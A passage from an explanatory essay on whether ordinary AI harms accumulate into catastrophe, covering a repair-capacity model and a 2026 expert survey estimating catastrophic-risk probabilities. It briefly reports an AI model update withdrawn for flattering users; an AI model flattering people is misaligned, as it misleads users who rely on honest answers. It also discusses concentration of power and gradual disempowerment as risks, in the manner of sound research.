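In all three rows society looks equally healthy before the shock, because it fully repairs each year's harm. But a shock of 25 would start a decline that never stops if yearly harm is 18 units, whereas society would soon recover from the same shock if yearly harm is 10 units. This illustrates the accumulative hypothesis, because ordinary harms use up the spare capacity that society needs in an emergency.

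The last column suggests a way to look for danger without knowing the threshold. As yearly harm rises, society takes longer to recover from the same small shock. Ecologists look for this kind of slowdown in lakes and animal populations that may be close to a tipping point. Researchers could similarly track whether courts are taking longer to correct wrong rulings, or publishers to retract papers with invented references.

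In practice, repair varies greatly between institutions. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, while publishers corrected almost none of the biomedical papers that contained invented references. There is also no common unit for measuring harm to courts, science and public health, so the model can clarify the dispute but not settle it.

### What 272 experts estimated

Without measurements of this kind, the main numbers available come from expert opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

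The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks that experts rated most severe.

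| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

The fifth was false information, at 12.8% without new safeguards. Inequality and unemployment, which are central to the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and Bales, still had an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm with practical measures in place. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which resemble much of the harm from bad advice and fading skills, ranked 20th of the 24 risks in severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

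Experts thought that practical measures would reduce every risk, which fits the view that ordinary correction helps. They also expected concentration of power to be especially persistent. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, so their advantage reinforces itself. This reasoning is close to the argument about gradual disempowerment.

The percentages are easy to misread because "catastrophic" covered much smaller harms than it does in the debate about existential risk. It included anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. If 2.5 billion people each lost $40, the total would reach $100 billion without endangering civilisation. The 18% for concentration of power is therefore not the probability of a permanent dictatorship.

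The study also can't test whether harms make each other worse, as the accumulative hypothesis assumes, because Saeri and colleagues asked about each risk separately. Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all had the same cause and always occurred together, the chance would be only 10%, but all 18 catastrophes would happen at once. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high combined probability from their figures.

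The individual figures are also open to doubt. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and 79% of the respondents came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues add that experts may find it easier to imagine a catastrophic cyberattack than a slow, catastrophic social change, which could make the estimates for gradual harms too low.

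Conditional questions would test the accumulative hypothesis more directly. Researchers could ask how likely a country is to recover within a year from a two-week national blackout, first with today's levels of unemployment and public trust, and then with much worse levels. Historians could check some of the answers by comparing how countries with strong and weak institutions recovered from similar wars, earthquakes and financial crises.
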